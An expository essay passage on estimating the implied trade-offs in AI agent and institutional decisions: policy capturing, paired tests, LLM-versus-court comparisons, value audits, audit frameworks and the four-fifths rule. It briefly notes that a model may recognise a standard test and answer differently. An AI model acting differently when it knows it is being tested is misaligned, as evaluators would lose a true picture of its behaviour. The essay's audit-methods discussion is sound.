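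No study from 2025 or 2026 directly compares how much AI discourages search with how much it encourages it. HCAMag cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62 percent of organizations were at least experimenting with AI agents, though most had not redesigned their workflows around them. That fits the more pessimistic view, in which firms give agents their old routines unchanged. But firms often take years to reorganize around a new technology, so the survey may have been too early to show it. The survey, Wiles's subgroup result and the evidence of correlated errors are together weak evidence that the narrowing effects are larger for now. A better test would count the alternative rules firms try before and after they adopt agents, and record which results they use to choose among them.

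Which results a firm measures could matter more than how many trials it runs. Suppose the shop tests 20 versions of the agent's instructions every month and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, including refunds. By March's standards, this is a lot of exploration. But the winning versions will tend to be the stricter ones, as they would if a vendor chose them by counting only the refund dollars saved. If the shop still doesn't measure wrongful refusals, frequent experiments could raise their rate from 3 percent to 5 percent much faster than neglect would.

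## How to read implied weights from decisions

Even a shop that has never counted its wrongful refusals has a log of the claims its agent paid and refused. An analyst can work backward from that log to estimate how much weight the agent gave to each fact about a customer. Researchers have long done this with the judgments of doctors, teachers and managers, and they call it policy capturing. (The stakeholder weights that Foster and Rawski found came from a close relative of this method.)

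### From a log to an exchange rate

The analyst first collects several hundred claims, some paid and some refused. She then codes what the agent knew about each one when it decided, such as how long the customer had been with the shop, how much she claimed and whether she sent a photograph. Facts that came to light later have to stay out, since they can't have influenced the decision. Finally, the analyst fits a logistic regression, a formula for the probability P that the agent pays. With only two facts it would be

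log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × (years of tenure) + b₂ × (hundreds of dollars claimed).

The left side is the log-odds of payment, which is 0 when payment and refusal are equally likely and rises as payment becomes more likely. Fitting finds the coefficients that make the agent's actual decisions most probable. Suppose it gives 1.6 for b₀, 0.4 for b₁ and −0.8 for b₂.

| Customer | Claim | Log-odds of payment | Probability of payment |
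|---|---|---|---|
| New | 200 dollars | 1.6 + 0 − 1.6 = 0 | 50% |
| New | 300 dollars | 1.6 + 0 − 2.4 = −0.8 | 31% |
| Two years' tenure | 200 dollars | 1.6 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.8 | 69% |
| Two years' tenure | 300 dollars | 1.6 + 0.8 − 2.4 = 0 | 50% |

Two years of tenure add 0.8 to the log-odds, and another 100 dollars of claim subtracts the same amount. So for this agent a year of tenure offsets 50 dollars of claim, a rate that probably appears nowhere in its instructions. The constant b₀ reflects the agent's overall leniency. If it fell to 0.6, the agent would refuse many more people, but a year of tenure would still offset 50 dollars.

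How much a fact matters in practice depends on both the exchange rate and how much customers differ on that fact. If tenure typically varies by three years between customers and claims by 50 dollars, the difference in tenure moves the log-odds by 1.2 and the difference in claims by 0.4. Analysts who want to compare importance therefore put all the facts on a common scale before fitting the formula.

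The rate of 50 dollars a year isn't necessarily a value either. The agent may pay long-standing customers more readily because they seldom lie, or because it gives loyalty some weight of its own. More decisions of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, so the analyst also needs to know which claims were honest.

### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, which needs no formula, the analyst takes a claim, changes a single fact, and runs both versions through the agent. A language model may decide the same claim differently on two runs, so one pair proves little. Suppose that in 200 pairs, 30 decisions change from refusal to payment when tenure goes from one year to three, and 6 change the other way. Longer tenure then probably makes payment more likely, and the 6 give a rough idea of how many of the 30 are due to chance.

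A series of such tests can find the exchange rate directly. The analyst raises the amount in steps until the agent refuses more often than it pays. If that happens at 200 dollars for a new customer and 300 for a two-year customer, two years again offset 100 dollars. At the rate from the regression above, the limit for a six-year customer would be 500 dollars. If the agent stops at 300 for her too, the years after the second don't raise the limit, which a single rate could not show.

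Economists have applied the same idea to people by sending employers similar résumés under different names. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports that in these studies, a typically African-American name made a call-back much less likely.

Paired tests work better than regression when facts are correlated in real cases. If nearly all long-standing customers also place large orders, the log contains few claims that could separate the effect of tenure from that of order size, but the analyst can invent claims that do. Paired tests also work better for rare facts, such as a customer mentioning a bereavement. Regression is more useful when nobody can rerun the decisions, as with clerks who have left, or when the analyst has thirty facts to check and no particular suspicion about which ones matter. A paired test can miss a substitute for the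 fact it changes. For example, changing a customer's name would have no effect on an agent that reacts to her neighborhood.

An analyst can combine the methods by inventing claims in which many facts vary independently, then fitting a regression to the agent's decisions. Economic games work similarly. In the earlier trial that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-4o played trust and bargaining games with varying payoffs. Its fitted dislike of being ahead of the other player was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its dislike of being behind was close to the human level. However, its choices hardly responded to the payoffs. A model that cooperates regardless of what it gives up isn't really making trade-offs, so the fitted weights may poorly predict its choices at other stakes.

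### Comparing an organization's weights with a model's

A firm may care less about the agent's exact weights than about whether they match its own. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested for such a match with Egon Brunswik's lens model, a tool from the psychology of judgment. It treats a judgment as a weighted sum of visible cues, as in the refund formula. Psychologists used it to compare the weight a person gives each cue with how well that cue predicts the outcome. Weller and Barkett instead compared the weights implied by an organization's past decisions with those implied by a language model's decisions on the same cases.

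They measured the match with cosine similarity:

cos θ = (b_org · b_model) / (‖b_org‖ × ‖b_model‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each of the organization's weights by the model's weight on the same cue and adds the results. The bottom divides by the overall size of each set of weights, so only their proportions matter. A score of 1 means identical proportions, 0 means no overall relationship, and −1 means exactly opposite weights.

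Two sets of weights can have a fairly high cosine and still differ a lot. Suppose the shop's weights are 0.4 for tenure and −0.8 for the amount claimed, on comparable scales, and the agent's are 0.8 and −0.4. The cosine is (0.32 + 0.32) / 0.8 = 0.8, but relative to the amount claimed, the agent gives a year of tenure four times as much weight as the shop does.

The first organization was the European Court of Human Rights. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 of its rulings on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles, without guidance.

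The models' cosines ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were also above 0.82, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither a model's price nor its performance on general benchmarks predicted its cosine. Models with higher cosines tended to make more accurate rulings (correlation 0.85).

The scores cover only part of the court's reasoning. Given one case with a violation and one without, a regression on the coded features would rank them correctly about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The top model had also coded the features, which may have helped it, although Grok did almost as well without having coded them.

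Telling the models which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators helped some of the worst-performing models. GPT-5.4-nano rose by 0.906 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.682. Telling models how their weights differed from the court's and asking them to correct themselves was less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.755, but Grok fell by 0.346.

### Same accuracy, very different policies

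The second study used a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer loans, each labeled as a good or bad risk. Five models classified the applicants, and Weller and Barkett compared the results on 600 cases, half of them good risks. A bank that approved everyone the model called a good risk would have approved 5.5 percent of applicants with DeepSeek-v3.2 and 68 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. Yet the two models' accuracy differed far less, at 52.5 percent for DeepSeek and 48.3 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

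Such different policies can be about equally accurate because half the applicants were good risks. Refusing everybody or approving everybody would be right half the time. A bank that looked only at accuracy would see two similarly poor models, although one would be about twelve times as likely as the other to approve an applicant.

A regression on the applicants' details predicted each model's decisions very well, so each model followed a fairly steady policy rather than answering at random. But the cosines between these policies and the one in the data ran only from −0.246 to 0.057, so none of them resembled it. Since all five models did about as badly as a coin toss, the study is better evidence of how much models can differ than of how a capable lending agent would behave.

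A higher score would not necessarily have been better, because a model with a cosine of 1 would also copy any unfair weights in the historical decisions. The applicants' details included sex, marital status, age and whether they were foreign workers. In the regression on the historical labels, personal status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13, similar to the weights on housing or length of employment. If loan officers once demanded more of foreign workers, an agent that matched their decisions perfectly would demand more of every foreign worker who applied later. Kleinberg and colleagues give the same warning about hiring programs that learn to predict whom a firm hired in the past instead of who did the job well.

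This dataset probably doesn't record the officers' judgments, though Weller and Barkett assume it does. Ulrike Grömping, a statistician who corrected its documentation in 2019, reported that a bank had granted all these loans in the 1970s and that the labels show whether borrowers kept to the contract. The weights would then reflect which of the borrowers accepted by the officers failed to repay. This weakens the study as a comparison with an organization's policy, but the argument about copying past decisions still holds wherever the records do contain decisions.

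When Weller and Barkett told the models about the historical weights, they adopted some and not others. The average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on personal status and sex stayed about the same, and the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models. Training against discrimination could explain this, but part of the drop may be arithmetic, because when one relative weight rises the others tend to fall.

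A model's implied weights need to be measured from its decisions, because its own account of them can be inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although that status carried little weight in its decisions once it had received the guidance.

### Separating who benefits from who is favored

Matching weights still don't show what either party values. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for inferring values from decisions and applied it to a Mexican aid program. They started from the observation that a program may put a family first because the family will gain more from the help, or because the program gives that family's welfare more weight.

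Suppose a transfer would improve one family's life by 10 units and another's by 6, and a program ranks them equally. It must then count each unit for the second family as 10/6, or about 1.7 times as much. Björkegren and colleagues extend this idea to many families and several kinds of benefit. They write the value of helping a family as

w × (b₁ × gain₁ + b₂ × gain₂ + … + a),

where w is the weight on the family's welfare, each b is the weight on one kind of gain, and a is the value of giving the help whatever its measured effects. They first estimate the gains and then find the weights that best explain the program's ranking of families.

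The program, PROGRESA, began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of about 20 dollars a month. The government introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages before 186 others, so researchers could estimate how much different households gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. The table shows how four characteristics affected a household's priority, before and after accounting for those gains. The figures are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no difference.

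| Characteristic | Effect on priority | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.606 | −0.174 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| One more person in the household | +0.116 | +0.104 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

PROGRESA gave indigenous households much higher priority, but they also gained much more from the money. Equal weights on everyone's welfare would have ranked them even higher, so the implied weight on their welfare was about 16 percent lower than for other households. This result depends partly on the assumption that an extra peso matters more to a household that consumes little. Without that assumption, the implied weight was slightly higher than for other households, though the difference was still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The safer conclusion is that the high priority was not evidence of favoritism.

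The lower weight looks like a value nobody chose. Officials classified households as poor or not poor by income, then used a statistical procedure to approximate that classification from household characteristics. No step required them to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count. A 2003 revision of the score implied a slightly positive weight of 0.062, close to the 0.065 that Björkegren and colleagues found when they surveyed Mexican residents in 2023.

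The same formula can also produce a ranking from a set of values. A program that cared only about school attendance would have given priority to richer and smaller households, which few people would guess from the words "education program". In a later article, *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that citizens' groups could do these "value audits" without a government's permission. The groups would still need good estimates of who gains, preferably from a randomized trial.

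The full method also needs at least one characteristic that affects how much a household gains but that officials don't care about in itself. For PROGRESA, the researchers used characteristics such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. If officials did care about these, that concern would wrongly appear in the results as a weight on consumption or health.

### Why more controls can hide unfair treatment

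At the shop, the probability that a claim is honest plays a role similar to a household's gain. If the shop investigated a random sample of claims, including some that the agent would refuse, it could compare new and long-standing customers whose claims were equally likely to be honest. Any remaining difference in how the agent treated them would be closer to a preference.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk a person they suspected of carrying a weapon. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

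| What the analysis held constant | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 |
| Everything on record before the frisk | 3 to 4 |
| Only the estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 |

The usual regression, which controls for everything in the records, makes the racial gap in frisking look small. But the records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which were associated with race and did little to predict weapons. Controlling for such a reason treats it as legitimate, and so removes much of the unfairness the analyst wants to find from the measured gap. When Jung and colleagues adjusted for risk alone, the gap grew, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons, yet less likely to be frisked.

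Which facts belong in the regression therefore depends on the question. An analyst who wants to describe the agent's rule should include everything the agent might have used. To find out whether some customers get worse treatment than their risk of fraud would justify, she should adjust for the risk of fraud alone. (Many of the bias audits that laws require adjust for nothing and simply compare rates.)

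The police learned whether someone had a weapon only if they frisked that person, just as the shop seldom learns whether a claim it refuses was true. Jung and colleagues therefore tested whether their results would hold if their risk estimates were wrong. Large gaps remained even if the estimates were off by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons, which was 1.7 percent.

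### Where the estimates mislead

A regression can use only the facts that somebody coded. Suppose long-standing customers write warmer messages and the agent responds to warmth. If the analyst leaves out tone, the coefficient on customer tenure will include part of tone's effect. A shop can record every word its agent received, which it may not be able to do for a clerk who talks to customers on the phone. But someone still has to code those words as variables, and may miss one that affects the agent's decisions.

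When cues are correlated, the regression can't reliably separate their weights. A customer's tenure and number of past orders usually grow together, so a slightly different sample of claims could change a coefficient of 0.4 on tenure to 0.1 on tenure and 0.3 on orders. The predictions would hardly change, but a year of tenure would appear to be worth about 12 dollars instead of 50.

Rules with thresholds and exceptions cause a different problem. An agent might pay every claim under 50 dollars, refuse every second claim within 90 days, and consider tenure only for the rest. A simple regression blends these rules into an average rate that fits hardly any customer. The analyst can hold back some decisions and test whether a more flexible method, such as a decision tree, predicts them much better than the regression does. If it does, she should estimate separate rates for different kinds of claim.

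Test cases may also differ from live ones. Invented claims tend to be short and complete, while real customers forget the photograph, write back angrily and have a history in the agent's memory. A model may recognize a standard test, as Phi 4 perhaps did with the dictator game. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the payoffs and wording from a very large set of possibilities, and treating it as a warning sign if the answers never change with the payoffs. They would also limit any certificate to the model version, instructions, tools and type of work tested, and require a new test if any of these changed.

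*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten models said they valued on a 40-item questionnaire with how they responded to concrete conflicts. In one conflict, an upstream country plans a water project that will give it control of the region and devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed a value, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared each value's standing relative to the others.

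| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflict | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (care for people close by) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (care for all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

If the shop's agent behaved this way, it might endorse treating all customers equally but favor whichever one is writing to it. The priorities also depended on the kind of conflict. When the prompt demanded an immediate, high-stakes choice, all ten models gave security more priority and nine gave tradition less. Giving a model the role of someone on one side of a conflict almost always moved its priorities toward that side.

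Some of the shift may come from the scenarios, since the researchers wrote the 36 templates and set each value against only certain others. Different conflicts might produce different changes. This gives the shop another reason to test the agent on refund claims, under the instructions it will have at work, rather than rely on its general opinions.

### Are algorithms easier to inspect than people?

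Most of these problems also affect regressions on human decisions, and people are harder to experiment on than algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can therefore make discrimination, and trade-offs in general, easier to detect. An inspector can't tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so she has to run it, but she can run it as often as she likes.

Their argument begins with how little anyone knows about why people choose as they do. People who discriminate may lie about it, and others don't know their own reasons. Recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé, and how they weigh what they see is largely unknown. Someone who builds a hiring algorithm, by contrast, has to specify what it should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it should learn from. The firm can store all three and hand them over. If a police department's algorithm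 ranks applicants by how many arrests they are likely to make, a critic can ask why it leaves out rapport with the community.

An algorithm of this kind can also help measure the tradeoffs in changing priorities. In one of their examples, a university predicts each applicant's first-year grades. It can then calculate how far average grades would fall, if at all, for each increase in the number of minority students it admits. People still have to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, but they can see how large it is.

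Kleinberg and colleagues say this requires that firms keep the data and the algorithm and that outsiders have access to them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

The argument concerns programs that learn to predict a specified outcome, such as the shop's fraud score, and only part of it applies to an agent that follows prose instructions. The case for experiments applies well. A clerk who saw the casserole claim twice with different customer names would notice, but an agent that starts each session fresh will not, and the shop can repeat the test hundreds of times overnight. To test properly, the shop has to reproduce all the agent's inputs, including its memory and tool results, and repeat each case because the answers vary.

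The argument about stated objectives applies poorly to AI agents. The instruction "Keep fraud low and customers happy" names two goals but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. The model's developer used measurable objectives in training, but probably none about refunds. Some developers publish the principles they train on, but Chen and colleagues point out that the text doesn't show how the finished system weighs those principles against each other. So a critic who wants to know how much weight an agent gives to an honest customer has to estimate it from the agent's decisions, as with a clerk.

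The shop also can't adjust the agent directly, as it can the cutoff on a fraud score. If it adds "be a little more lenient" to the agent's instructions, nobody knows in advance how far the boundary will move, or whether the agent will become more lenient toward everyone or only toward polite customers. The shop could roughly reproduce the university's calculation by rerunning old claims under several wordings, but it would again need to know which claims were honest, and it would learn only about the wordings it tried.

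Kleinberg and colleagues also propose that outsiders check for hidden discrimination by training their own version of an algorithm on the same data. A shop or a regulator can't do that with a large commercial language model. They can only test the finished product, and once the vendor withdraws that version, nobody can rerun a disputed refusal. The analyst then has only the log, as she would if a clerk had made the decision and then left.

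## What audits in firms examine and what they miss

An analyst can estimate the weights in the shop's refund decisions without learning whether anyone approved those weights. An auditor might find out by interviewing staff and requesting documents. But audits usually compare a system with a standard somebody has already set. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote an engineering definition of an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans and specifications. An agent that refuses claims above 0.2 would pass such an audit if the shop's specification says to refuse them.

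### An internal audit from start to finish

Raji and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, designed an audit for a firm's own staff to carry out before launching an AI system. Outside auditors can often only send a system inputs and study its outputs, but employees can also look at training data, unfinished versions and planning documents. Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit's five stages with two invented products, a program that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles.

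The auditors begin with scoping, in which they ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the firm's declared principles apply. At the kitchenware shop they might write down "prevent fraud" and "treat customers fairly". Nobody there would object to either principle, but the list wouldn't show how much of one the shop gives up for the other.

Auditors are most likely to find an unchosen trade-off during mapping, the next stage. They work out who built each part of the system, read the records of earlier versions and interview the people involved. They also start a list of possible failures. With the child abuse program, a false alarm could break up a family, and a miss could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues write that deciding which error to prioritize "is a question about values", and they want interviewers to bring out the assumptions behind each measure.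 At the shop, the manager might say the vendor set the 0.2, the vendor might say it came from the shop's old settings, and finance might say it has always been there.

The auditors then collect documents, including model cards, which describe how developers built and tested a model and its intended use, and datasheets, which do the same for data. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors may ask the team to write it, or write it themselves. This works well for describing how a system operates now, but it is risky for explaining why people made the choices behind it. Someone who explains the 0.2 five years later may offer a sensible guess, which the next auditor will read as a record of the decision.

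In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. An outdated cutoff can easily pass this stage because the agent is following its instructions exactly. The testers won't see a failure unless somebody listed "refuses honest customers" as a risk during mapping.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the test results with the firm's principles, and the firm decides whether to launch, change or drop the system. Engineers will want to know what results are good enough, such as how close the error rates for two groups have to be. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any. A firm therefore has to pick its own number, and may pick it as casually as it picked the one under audit. The auditors keep all the documents in a design history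 file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that others can later reconstruct the main decisions.

Because both products are invented, the framework doesn't show how often auditors find such trade-offs in practice. Raji and colleagues also admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. An auditor employed by the shop may be slow to question a cutoff that saves the shop money.

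### What to collect from an agent

The framework dates from 2020 and mainly concerns models that make predictions. An agent's auditor needs more than a model card. For the shop's refund agent, a reasonable list would be:

| Evidence | What the auditor could learn about the 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Instructions and memory, with their edit history | When the number first appeared, who typed it and what else changed that day |
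| Logs of inputs, tool calls and decisions, with the model version | Whether the agent really applies it, and to how many customers |
| Overrides by staff | Where people who know the customers disagree with it |
| Escalations | Which claims reach a clerk and which never do |
| The criteria for evaluating the agent | Which mistakes the shop counts when it compares versions |
| The name of whoever approved each threshold, with the date and the reason | Whether anyone with authority compared it with alternatives |

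Each item can mislead. The edit history shows who typed the number, but that person may have been an engineer copying it from a vendor's manual. A lack of overrides could mean that the clerks agree with the agent or that they have no way to override it. The last row will often be blank, and the auditor should report the blank as a finding instead of asking someone to fill it in.

### Reconstructing the routine from its logs

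Logs can also show how the whole refund routine runs, including the parts that people perform. The technique is called process mining, and the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst did much to develop it. Each entry in the log needs a case number, an activity and a time. Software sorts the entries for each case by time, counts how often one activity directly follows another, and draws the result as a map. Suppose the shop's log of 1,000 claims contains these sequences:

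| What happened after the agent scored the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Agent paid | 700 |
| Agent refused | 180 |
| Agent refused, customer complained, clerk paid | 60 |
| Agent sent the claim to a clerk, clerk paid | 50 |
| Agent sent the claim to a clerk, clerk refused | 10 |

Under the shop's policy, refusals are final. The agent refused 240 claims, but all 60 customers who complained got their money. So the shop's actual rule is to refuse doubtful claims unless the customer objects, which favors confident people over honest ones. Clerks also paid 50 of the 60 claims that the agent sent them. Either the clerks are lenient or many of the claims the agent treats as doubtful are fine, and the auditor would have to examine the claims to tell which.

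Software can also compare the log with a written procedure and list every case that departs from the procedure, which specialists call conformance checking. The times in the log can show that a required review isn't really happening, as when a clerk who must review every large refusal approves forty of them in one minute.

Process mining shows the order of events but not the reasons for them. Some programs also fit a rule to each decision point in the process map, for example by finding which facts distinguish the claims the agent paid from those it refused. These rules have the same weaknesses as other statistical estimates of weights. The map also leaves out anything nobody logged, such as a phone call in which a clerk talks a customer out of complaining.

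### New York City's bias audits

Some audits are compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must post the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

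A published ratio based on the median score can be misleading if the employer uses a different cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other will score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent, the rates are about 6.0 and 4.0 percent, and the ratio is 0.66.

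*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two firms could use identical software, and only the one that admits to giving the score the most weight would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the firm has no such tool, considers itself exempt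 or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the level at which federal agencies have traditionally begun to suspect discrimination. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an employer to fix anything. But a low ratio could help someone sue under federal law, so an employer may consider it safer to risk the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day than to post the audit. The published audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous applicants, because the groups were too small.

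Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city has promised improvements.

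Better enforcement would produce more reports, but they would still omit much of what someone auditing trade-offs needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can meet the law's requirements without asking what the tool rewards or who decided what it should reward.

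### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The 0.8 in these discussions is an inherited number. According to Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals in 1971 to advise on employment tests, and it published the resulting guidelines in October 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official explanation of why the panel chose four fifths, but they did find an anecdotal account from the people involved, in which one camp wanted 70 percent, another wanted 90, and the panel compromised on 80.

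The panel would have preferred a proper statistical test, but the officials who had to enforce the guidelines could not have carried one out, so it wanted a simple rule. A 1974 federal memo adopted the four-fifths rule as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and in 1978 the rule became part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to find the serious ones.

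Computers have since made statistical tests easy, so the rule's flaws matter more. It ignores sample size. A firm that hires five of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.6, though chance could easily explain the difference. A firm that hires 50 percent of 10,000 men and 41 percent of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though a gap that large in a sample that size is very unlikely to arise by chance.

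The rule also compares only success rates. Suppose the shop pays 98 percent of claims from one neighborhood and 90 percent from another. The ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, yet customers in the second neighborhood are five times as likely to be refused.

Courts now rely more on statistical significance, and one federal court held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not enough to defeat a discrimination claim. Meanwhile, Watkins and Chen found that programmers had built the four-fifths threshold into popular software for checking fairness, often without the legal context. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, point out that regulators applied such tests to past decisions to see whether a practice needed investigation, whereas developers now use them as a target while building a model. A developer who tries many versions and keeps one that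 scores 0.81 has met the target, but has also used a rough signal meant for investigators to decide how much inequality to accept.

The Uniform Guidelines, which made the 0.8 threshold well known, may soon be rescinded, but that wouldn't remove the number from software that already uses it. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The federal personnel office has since removed references to them from its hiring rules, and the EEOC plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still face claims over unequal results because the opinion doesn't have the force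 of law.

### Assessments in Europe and Colorado

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach than New York's law. It requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected and what harm could follow. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organization will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an ordinary private employer's hiring tool or a shop's refund agent.

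The part of the Act that contains Article 27 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed that date. That part will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

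An Article 27 assessment could expose a trade-off that nobody chose. A bank that has to describe whom its lending agent might harm may start asking how many creditworthy applicants the agent refuses. But the article doesn't require the bank to say who set the approval cutoff or which other cutoffs they considered.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care and annual impact assessments on firms that use AI for important decisions about people. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops both requirements but keeps duties to disclose the use of such systems and to keep records. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. LawFuel reports that a court stay also blocks enforcement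 of the new law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The records may be the most useful part for auditors, because a firm that keeps them can at least reconstruct a decision later.

### Ritual or remedy

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, doubted that more auditing means more control. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he examined how auditing had spread through British public life, including hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they checked whether an organization had a system for checking its own work. Organizations responded by producing whatever auditors could verify. Audits reassured the people who relied on them, whether or not anything had improved. When an audit failed, the usual response was to demand more audits.

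Employers in New York can post a page of ratios, but Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to guide a job seeker.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how audits can become a ritual and one way to prevent it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied industrial pollution audits in which factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

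Publishing an audit's results can also push companies to fix their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs of the three companies named in that audit. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for that group. The timing makes it likely that the audit had an effect, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment and a company can tune its product to a known test.

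Even Local Law 144 may have changed some behavior. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making firms pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools.

The outcome Power criticizes is common but not inevitable. The audits in Gujarat and of the face programs measured results directly, and the auditors did not depend on the audited firms for payment. They also had an easier question than an auditor at the shop would. The law had already set a pollution limit, and hardly anyone would defend a face program that fails mostly on darker-skinned women, but no law or consensus sets how many honest customers a shop may refuse in order to stop one fraud.

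### Asking who chose the standard

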